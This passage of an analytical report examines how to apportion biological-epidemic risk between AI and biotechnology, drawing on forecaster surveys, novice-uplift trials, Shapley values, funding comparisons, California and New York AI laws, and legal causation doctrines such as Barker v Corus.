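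A later survey makes it doubtful that the experts meant the 1.5% literally. If they had, their forecast should now be 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey took place after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test, and the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. Its definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the figure if anything.

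One explanation is that the new forecasters hadn't heard about the test result or didn't think it mattered much. Another is that people give dramatic answers when a question draws their attention to a single hypothetical development, and calmer ones when they have to weigh everything at once. The two groups were also different people, and opinions varied widely. In the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the AI ability added nothing, but it is a good reason not to treat the 80% as a description of the present.

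### What the trials found

Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices worked with or without access to language models. The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which four of the 77 novices with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models therefore either did not help or helped too little for the trial to detect.

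The much larger gain on written questions, about fourfold, comes from a second trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices had up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems, and those with language models beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The trial was small, with ten people from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how they worked.

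The table treats each result as a risk ratio and converts it into an attributable fraction.

| Result | Ratio of success with AI to success without | AI's fraction | Range of the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and computer tasks | 4.16 | 76% | 62% to 85% |
| Typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.4 | 29% | −35% to 62% |
| All three central laboratory tasks | 0.79 | −27% | −317% to 62% |

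A negative fraction means that people did worse with AI. The last range is so lopsided because the fraction can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit. That range is based on only nine people who succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the lower rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. Participants with language models also got further on average, even when they did not finish.

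The trials can't be combined by multiplying their results, because the laboratory participants also had to find out what to do before doing it. The 1.4 already includes whatever AI contributed to their knowledge, so multiplying it by 4.16 counts that contribution twice. The product, 5.8, corresponds to a fraction of 83%, which is almost exactly what the forecasts imply, but only by coincidence.

The laboratory trial is more relevant, because causing an epidemic requires physical work. But its participants were novices. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than the people using them, which suggests that users will learn to use them better with practice. Both trials used models from 2025, which developers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

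### How forecasters used the laboratory result

Before they knew the result, the forecasters in the later survey expected 12% of novices to succeed without language models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were closest, at 8% and 16%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

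The 0.1-point fall doesn't measure how much risk the forecasters had attributed to AI, because the trial showed both that AI helped less than they had expected and that novices were worse at laboratory work than they had expected, with or without AI.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. AI's attributable fraction would be 80% among the trial's participants, but the forecasts imply only 57% for epidemics. The lower figure is plausible because much of the risk may come from people who are not novices, and laboratory success is only one of several stages. If half of the participants succeeded, the median forecast rose to 1.3%, which implies an attributable fraction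 of 77%.

The same forecasters expected about 7% of participants with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The median forecaster therefore considered the scenarios that give shares of 57% and 77% unlikely. Forecasters in the earlier survey underestimated how quickly AI would do well on written tests, expecting it to match the best virologists only after 2030. Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory.

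### The sceptical reading

Some researchers think the evidence doesn't support a share of any size. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on whether language models and biological design tools increase the risk. It found that the studies were few and new, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency, and concluded that the evidence up to late 2024 did not justify the popular concern.

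The sceptics were right about the quality of the evidence, and the laboratory trial later gave them some support. But a lack of good evidence that AI increases the risk does not rule out a large effect. Their review also came before models overtook expert virologists on written tests, so even if its conclusion was correct for the models of 2024, it could be a poor guide to those of 2026.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Companies faced the same choice in 2025, when they added safeguards after inconclusive tests. A test that can't rule out an effect sets no lower limit on AI's share of the risk, so someone could support the companies' caution and still believe that the share was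 close to zero.

Better forecasting methods will help only up to a point. Cybersecurity experts can check their judgement against decades of recorded incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity experts have no equivalent record, because effectively no one has attempted a sophisticated modern attack. Some researchers hope that language models could stand in for scarce and expensive experts. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, the models' estimates can correlate closely with those of human experts. However, groups of human experts disagree with each other, so it isn't clear which group a model should match.

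### Two empty cells

Suppose that all these doubts disappeared and the 0.3% and 1.5% were exactly right. The four-world table would still be half empty.

| | Earlier biotechnology | Biotechnology of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI ability | not asked | 0.3% |
| With the AI ability | not asked | 1.5% |

Williams and colleagues varied what AI could do and left biotechnology to develop as the experts expected. Righetti did the same. The laboratory trial belongs in the right-hand column too, since Hong and colleagues gave both groups the same fully equipped laboratory. The trial also excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. If Hong and colleagues had varied the equipment too, they could have measured how much AI helps people with less equipment, at least for laboratory tasks.

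The next table fills the empty cells with three invented guesses. In every row, AI's but-for effect is 1.2 percentage points and its attributable fraction is 80%.

| Guess | Neither advance | AI only | Biotechnology's attributable fraction | AI's Shapley share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer biotechnology matters little | 0.25% | 1.4% | 7% | 94% |
| The two effects multiply | 0.1% | 0.5% | 67% | 57% |
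| AI is no use with older methods | 0.1% | 0.1% | 93% | 43% |

If neither advance ever lowers the risk, the survey's two known figures mean that AI's Shapley share of the rise could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It is 40% if the risk would be zero without the biotechnology advance, even with AI, and 100% if the biotechnology advance makes no difference.

Righetti's model multiplies the stages of risk together, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because AI and laboratory equipment both affect the same stage, whether a person can do the technical work. If they affected different stages, with AI multiplying one by seven and biotechnology doubling another, removing AI would eliminate about 86% of the risk whatever the state of biotechnology. But someone with poor equipment may gain nothing from good advice, in which case AI's multiplier would shrink as the equipment got worse. The model gives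 the multiplier only for today's equipment.

Forecasters could fill the cells by also estimating the risk in 2028, with and without the AI ability, if the price and availability of laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA had stayed at, say, 2010 levels. These estimates would be even more speculative than the existing ones, because nobody expects those conditions to occur.

### Safeguards on each side

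The question about safeguards comes closest to varying both causes. Restricting AI models acts on AI's side, and screening DNA orders acts on the physical side. Starting from the world in which AI lets half of non-experts complete the laboratory task, the experts' figures fit into a table like this:

| | No screening requirement | Mandatory screening |
|---|---|---|
| No AI safeguards | 1.25% | x |
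| AI safeguards | y | 0.4% |

Together the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or 68% of the risk. The 0.4% forecast assumes both, so we can't infer from it how much either would achieve alone. If each removed the same proportion of the risk, whether or not the other was in place, x and y would both be about 0.7%. If either were enough by itself, both would be 0.4%, and adding the second safeguard would not reduce the risk further. Screening also differs from undoing the advance in biotechnology, because it would leave the new methods available to customers who pass the checks.

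Comparing the 0.4% with the original 0.3% overstates how much of AI's effect the safeguards would cancel, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. With the same screening and no AI, the risk might be well below 0.3%, and AI would then account for more than 0.1 points of the 0.4%.

### When both claims are true

People who work on these risks often seem to disagree about what drives them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who worries that a rented AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that most of the measures needed to reduce biological risk don't involve AI. Batalis agreed and pointed to basic gaps in biosecurity, and the article suggests DNA screening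 as a good place to start.

All of them could be right. In the third row of the table of guesses, the risk would be 80% lower without the AI ability and 93% lower without the biotechnology advance. Someone who says AI drives the risk is describing the first reduction, and someone who says physical capability drives it is describing the second. They would contradict each other only if one of them added that the other cause made little difference. Manheim's remark doesn't include that claim. A measure unrelated to AI, such as screening, can prevent an attack that would have been impossible without AI.

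A substantive disagreement would be about which row of that table is closest to the truth, and past attacks do little to settle it. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge has stopped people from using biological weapons. If something else stopped them, such as a lack of equipment or motive, then an AI that supplied only knowledge would have added little risk so far, and the 80% would be far too high.

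## Which figure does a funder, a regulator or a court need?

Grant-makers need to know how much risk a given sum of money would remove, which depends partly on what the available measures cost. AI's share of biological risk would not tell them where to spend, although they are among the people who most want to know it.

### Risk removed per dollar

In the four-world table, the Shapley value attributes 0.4 points of the rise in risk to AI and 0.5 to biotechnology. Suppose that safeguards good enough to cancel everything the AI advance adds would cost $100 million a year. Equivalent controls on biotechnology would cost $400 million, because they would have to cover thousands of laboratories and suppliers. Suppose also that spending part of either sum cancels the same part of that technology's effect. A foundation with $90 million a year could spend it in several ways:

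| Spending | Yearly risk afterwards | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on biotechnology | 0.82% | 0.18 points |
| Divided by Shapley value ($40 million on AI, $50 million on biotechnology) | 0.65% | 0.35 points |
| Everything on AI | 0.37% | 0.63 points |

AI has the smaller share of the risk, yet spending all the money on AI removes almost twice as much risk as dividing it according to Shapley value. The foundation could make this comparison without calculating a share.

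It could also compare biological risk with other problems. If every epidemic killed a million people, each 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year. The table below gives the cost of preventing one of these deaths.

| Measure | Risk removed | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| AI safeguards alone | 0.7 points | about $14,000 |
| Biotechnology controls alone | 0.8 points | $50,000 |
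| AI safeguards, with biotechnology controls already in place | 0.1 points | $100,000 |
| Biotechnology controls, with AI safeguards already in place | 0.2 points | $200,000 |

When two causes reinforce each other, the remedies for them overlap. Either measure here removes the 0.6 points of interaction, so each becomes much worse value once the other is in place.

This matters when two foundations each fund one of the measures. If the first reports that it removed 0.7 points and the second that it removed 0.8, together they claim 1.5 points, although the whole risk was only 1.0. They actually removed 0.9. They could report that figure jointly, or agree to split it as 0.4 and 0.5 in their annual reports, where the choice of rule has little consequence. For the next grant, they should use what another dollar would achieve given everything already funded.

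Real measures would be more complicated than these. The first few million dollars usually achieve more than the last few, and controls that slowed vaccine research would do harm not included in their budget. These complications change how much risk each dollar removes, but they don't make AI's or biotechnology's share of the risk a more useful figure.

### A rise above a stated baseline

A regulator who has to decide when an AI model is too dangerous to release needs a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. It recommends distinguishing "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing each with an appropriate base case.

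An increase in risk should be given in percentage points. Suppose one model raises the yearly risk of one kind of attack from 0.001% to 0.01%, and another raises the risk of a different kind from 1.0% to 1.5%. The first model's attributable fraction is 90% and the second's is 33%, but the second adds more than fifty times as much risk. A regulator who set the threshold at an attributable fraction of 50% would stop the first model and allow the second.

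The regulator also has to define the baseline and keep it fixed, or a series of small increases could each fall below the threshold while together exceeding it.

Raman and colleagues warn that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear threshold. Companies and governments therefore often use a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. A margin seems right for epidemics, where forecasters who agree about a model's capabilities can still disagree widely about the danger.

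### "Materially contribute"

Legislators in California and New York have avoided shares. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things in that incident, such as giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a biological weapon. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

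Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, when it covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people that a model had "caused or materially enabled". The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the old definition with California's, including the 50-person threshold and the words "materially contribute". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same definition in its summary of the final law.

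Several things can materially contribute to the same harm, so nobody has to divide the harm among them. If an attack needed both a chatbot and modern laboratory equipment, the equipment would not make the chatbot's contribution any less material. In the four-world table, 0.7 points of the risk would not exist without AI, which is surely a material contribution whether AI's share is put at 40% or 70%. But neither definition sets a minimum size for a contribution, so courts and regulators will have to decide the marginal cases.

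Both laws also set a reference world, though they don't use the term. They exclude the risk from information that the public can already find elsewhere in "a substantially similar form", unless the other source is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but can't argue that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same help. The scope of the exclusion depends on how "similar" is interpreted. A chatbot that assembles scattered facts and answers follow-up questions may provide help that no library does, even if every fact is in print.

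These definitions cover less than this report means by biological risk. They leave out laboratory accidents, unless a model did one of the other listed things, such as escaping its developer's control. They also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which probably excludes most specialised biological design tools. If an AI agent used such a tool to help an attacker, the harm would still count as long as the agent materially contributed to it.

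### More likely than not

A court that awards damages after the event may need a percentage, at least to check whether it is above 50%. In most civil cases, claimants have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. When the evidence is statistical, many American courts have expressed this standard as a risk ratio. If an exposure more than doubles the risk, the attributable fraction is more than 50%, and the court concludes that the exposure probably caused the claimant's disease.

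Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* gives examples of relative risk being used to decide what caused a particular person's illness. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), people who had developed a nerve disease after a swine flu vaccination sued the government, and the court held that a risk ratio above two was enough to meet their burden of proof. The first edition of the American judges' reference manual on scientific evidence, from 1994, gave the same threshold, though the second edition was more nuanced. *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces* reports that insurance schemes in some countries use a doubled risk to decide whether a cancer counts as work-related.

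Under this rule, a small change in the risk ratio near the threshold decides whether everyone or no one is compensated. If 1,000 exposed people have a disease and the risk ratio is 1.9, about 474 of them would have escaped the disease without the exposure, but none of the 1,000 is compensated. If the risk ratio is 2.1, about 524 would have escaped it, and all 1,000 are compensated in full.

Greenland (1999) raises a deeper objection in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*. He says that experts who advise courts commonly treat the attributable fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a particular person's disease, and that this error has entered precedents and legislation. The attributable fraction counts only excess cases, but the exposure may also have contributed to others. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* adds that courts also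 treat an exposure as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an extreme example in which an exposure only hastens deaths that would have happened before the end of the study anyway. The risk ratio is 1, even though the exposure caused the deaths by the courts' definition.

Causation can therefore be probable even when the risk ratio is two or less, as *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* also argues. Schachtman Law replies that claimants carry the burden of proof, and that researchers can study subgroups when there is serious evidence that a disease's timing matters. This is a fair point about who should lose when the evidence is incomplete, but it does not make the attributable fraction equal to the probability of causation.

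According to *Epidemiological evidence in law*, South Korea's Supreme Court held that when a disease has many causes, evidence that an exposure raises the risk does not by itself show that the exposure caused a particular person's illness.

If a court applied the doubled-risk rule to an epidemic in the four-world table, AI would pass with 70% and biotechnology with 80%. The court could find, without contradiction, that both had probably caused the same epidemic.

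### Radiation, smoking and silica

The rules of a compensation scheme can define the percentage it uses. Under the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act of 2000, the United States pays $150,000 to people who developed cancer after working with radiation in the nuclear weapons programme, if the radiation was "at least as likely as not" the cause. Officials estimate the worker's dose and calculate a probability of causation with the attributable-fraction formula. The Act requires them to use the upper end of a 99% range rather than the best estimate, so someone whose best estimate is 20% can qualify if the uncertainty is wide enough. Congress chose this rule to give workers the benefit of the doubt, so the resulting percentage should be used only to decide payment and not quoted as the share of cancers due to radiation.

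The Act also requires officials to take smoking into account, which needs an assumption about how the effects of smoking and radiation combine. Suppose radiation doubles a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer and smoking multiplies it by ten. If the two effects multiply, radiation raises a smoker's risk from 10 to 20 times that of an unexposed non-smoker, and the probability of causation is 50%. If they add, the risk rises from 10 to 11 times, and the probability is 9%. Before any allowance for uncertainty, the same worker would qualify if the effects multiply but not if they add.

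A proposal from Israel has a similar weakness. In *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims*, Ellenberg, Weber and colleagues (2026) suggest that medical experts use the Shapley value to divide a disease among its causes. The share assigned to work would have to be more than 50% under one legal standard, or at least 20% under another that requires only a substantial contribution. In their example, a construction worker with lung cancer had smoked and breathed silica dust, which raises the risk 1.8 times. They assign about 45% of the disease to silica and 55% to smoking.

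But 45% is roughly the attributable fraction for a risk ratio of 1.8, and the 55% looks like the remainder. If smoking multiplies the risk by ten and the two effects multiply, the Shapley value gives silica 24% and smoking 70%, and the remaining 6% is the risk the worker would have had anyway. If the effects add instead, silica's share is only 7%, and the worker would fail even the lower standard. Ellenberg and colleagues say their numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how easily someone can mistake one kind of share for another, even while recommending the right method.

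### Barker v Corus

In the English case *Barker v Corus* (2006), the judges had to divide liability for a death from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs caused by asbestos. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for two companies and later while self-employed, and medical science could not establish which period was responsible. An earlier decision had relaxed the but-for test for such cases, so that an employer who had materially increased the risk could be liable.

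The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. If an employer had since gone out of business without insurance, the victim's family would lose that employer's share. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma less than three months later, in the Compensation Act 2006. A victim can now claim the full amount from any one of the responsible employers, who can then seek contributions from the others. When courts divide the compensation among the employers, they must consider how long each one exposed the victim, unless the employers agree on another basis or the court thinks another is more appropriate.

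Parliament thus separated two problems that the judges had solved with one percentage. The victim's compensation no longer depends on how responsibility is split, and the split only determines what the employers owe each other. The split can be calculated because months of exposure to asbestos, like tonnes of carbon dioxide, can be counted. If one employer is responsible for twelve months and another for six, they can divide the bill two to one. There is no comparable unit for splitting biological risk between AI and biotechnology.

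### Dividing a bill by the Shapley value

The Shapley value can divide damages even when the wrongdoers' contributions have no common unit. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) treats the people who jointly caused a loss as players in a cooperative game, and deals mainly with harms that follow one another. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian, causing a loss of $400,000, and a surgeon's mistake in treating the injury then raises the loss to $1 million. The driver alone caused the first $400,000, but the other $600,000 required both, since there would have been no operation without the injury. The Shapley value splits the $600,000 equally, so the driver owes $700,000 and the surgeon $300,000.

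A court might think the surgeon was more at fault. The weighted Shapley value allows for this by dividing the joint part unequally. If the surgeon's fault counts twice as much as the driver's, the surgeon owes $400,000 and the driver $600,000. Ferey and Dehez show that this matches the procedure in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that procedure, courts first divide damages by causation as far as they can and then divide the rest by responsibility.

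The weights play the same role as λ in the earlier split of the interaction, and mathematics alone does not determine them. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. They prove that the acceptable judgments are exactly those that some set of weights produces. In the example, the driver could owe anything from $400,000 to $1 million. The court has to choose, and it can justify its choice because it has heard how each of the two behaved. AI and biotechnology have no degree of fault on which to base such a choice, although the companies that sell them might.

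The method also works where the but-for test fails. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, also from 2016, Ferey and Dehez return to the two fires that merge and destroy a house. Neither fire was necessary, but they point out that each still contributed. Under the Shapley value, the two people who lit the fires each pay half. They suggest using it as a benchmark when one wrongdoer has already paid the victim in full and wants the others to pay their share.

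The objections to the Shapley value as a measure of risk are much weaker in court. The shares have to add up to the total because someone has to pay the full damages. The players are also identified, so nobody can change the split by counting biotechnology as two causes instead of one, though courts may still have to decide whether a group of companies counts as one defendant. Damages are in money, which settles the choice between points and logarithms. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023), a paper on price-fixing, requires that the split stay the same whatever currency or unit of quantity the court uses, and finds that only the Shapley value meets this condition and a few others.

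*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that dividing damages by the Shapley value gives potential wrongdoers the right incentives to take care, essentially because the victim gets full compensation.

Ferey and Dehez state that they consider causation after the damage has occurred. With a forecast risk, there is no damage to compensate yet. The interaction can stay on its own line, because no victim goes uncompensated if it is left undivided. Forecasters don't need a rule that makes the shares add up to 100%, and if they used one, people might rely on the shares to decide what to fund.

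If a government charged AI developers and biotechnology companies for, say, a stockpile of vaccines, it would need a rule that divided the whole cost between them. The Shapley value would be a reasonable place to start. If the stockpile cost $900 million and officials accepted the four-world table, AI developers would pay $400 million and biotechnology companies $500 million. This split would not show which industry needs safeguards first, because at the costs assumed earlier, making AI safe would still be the cheaper way to reduce the risk.
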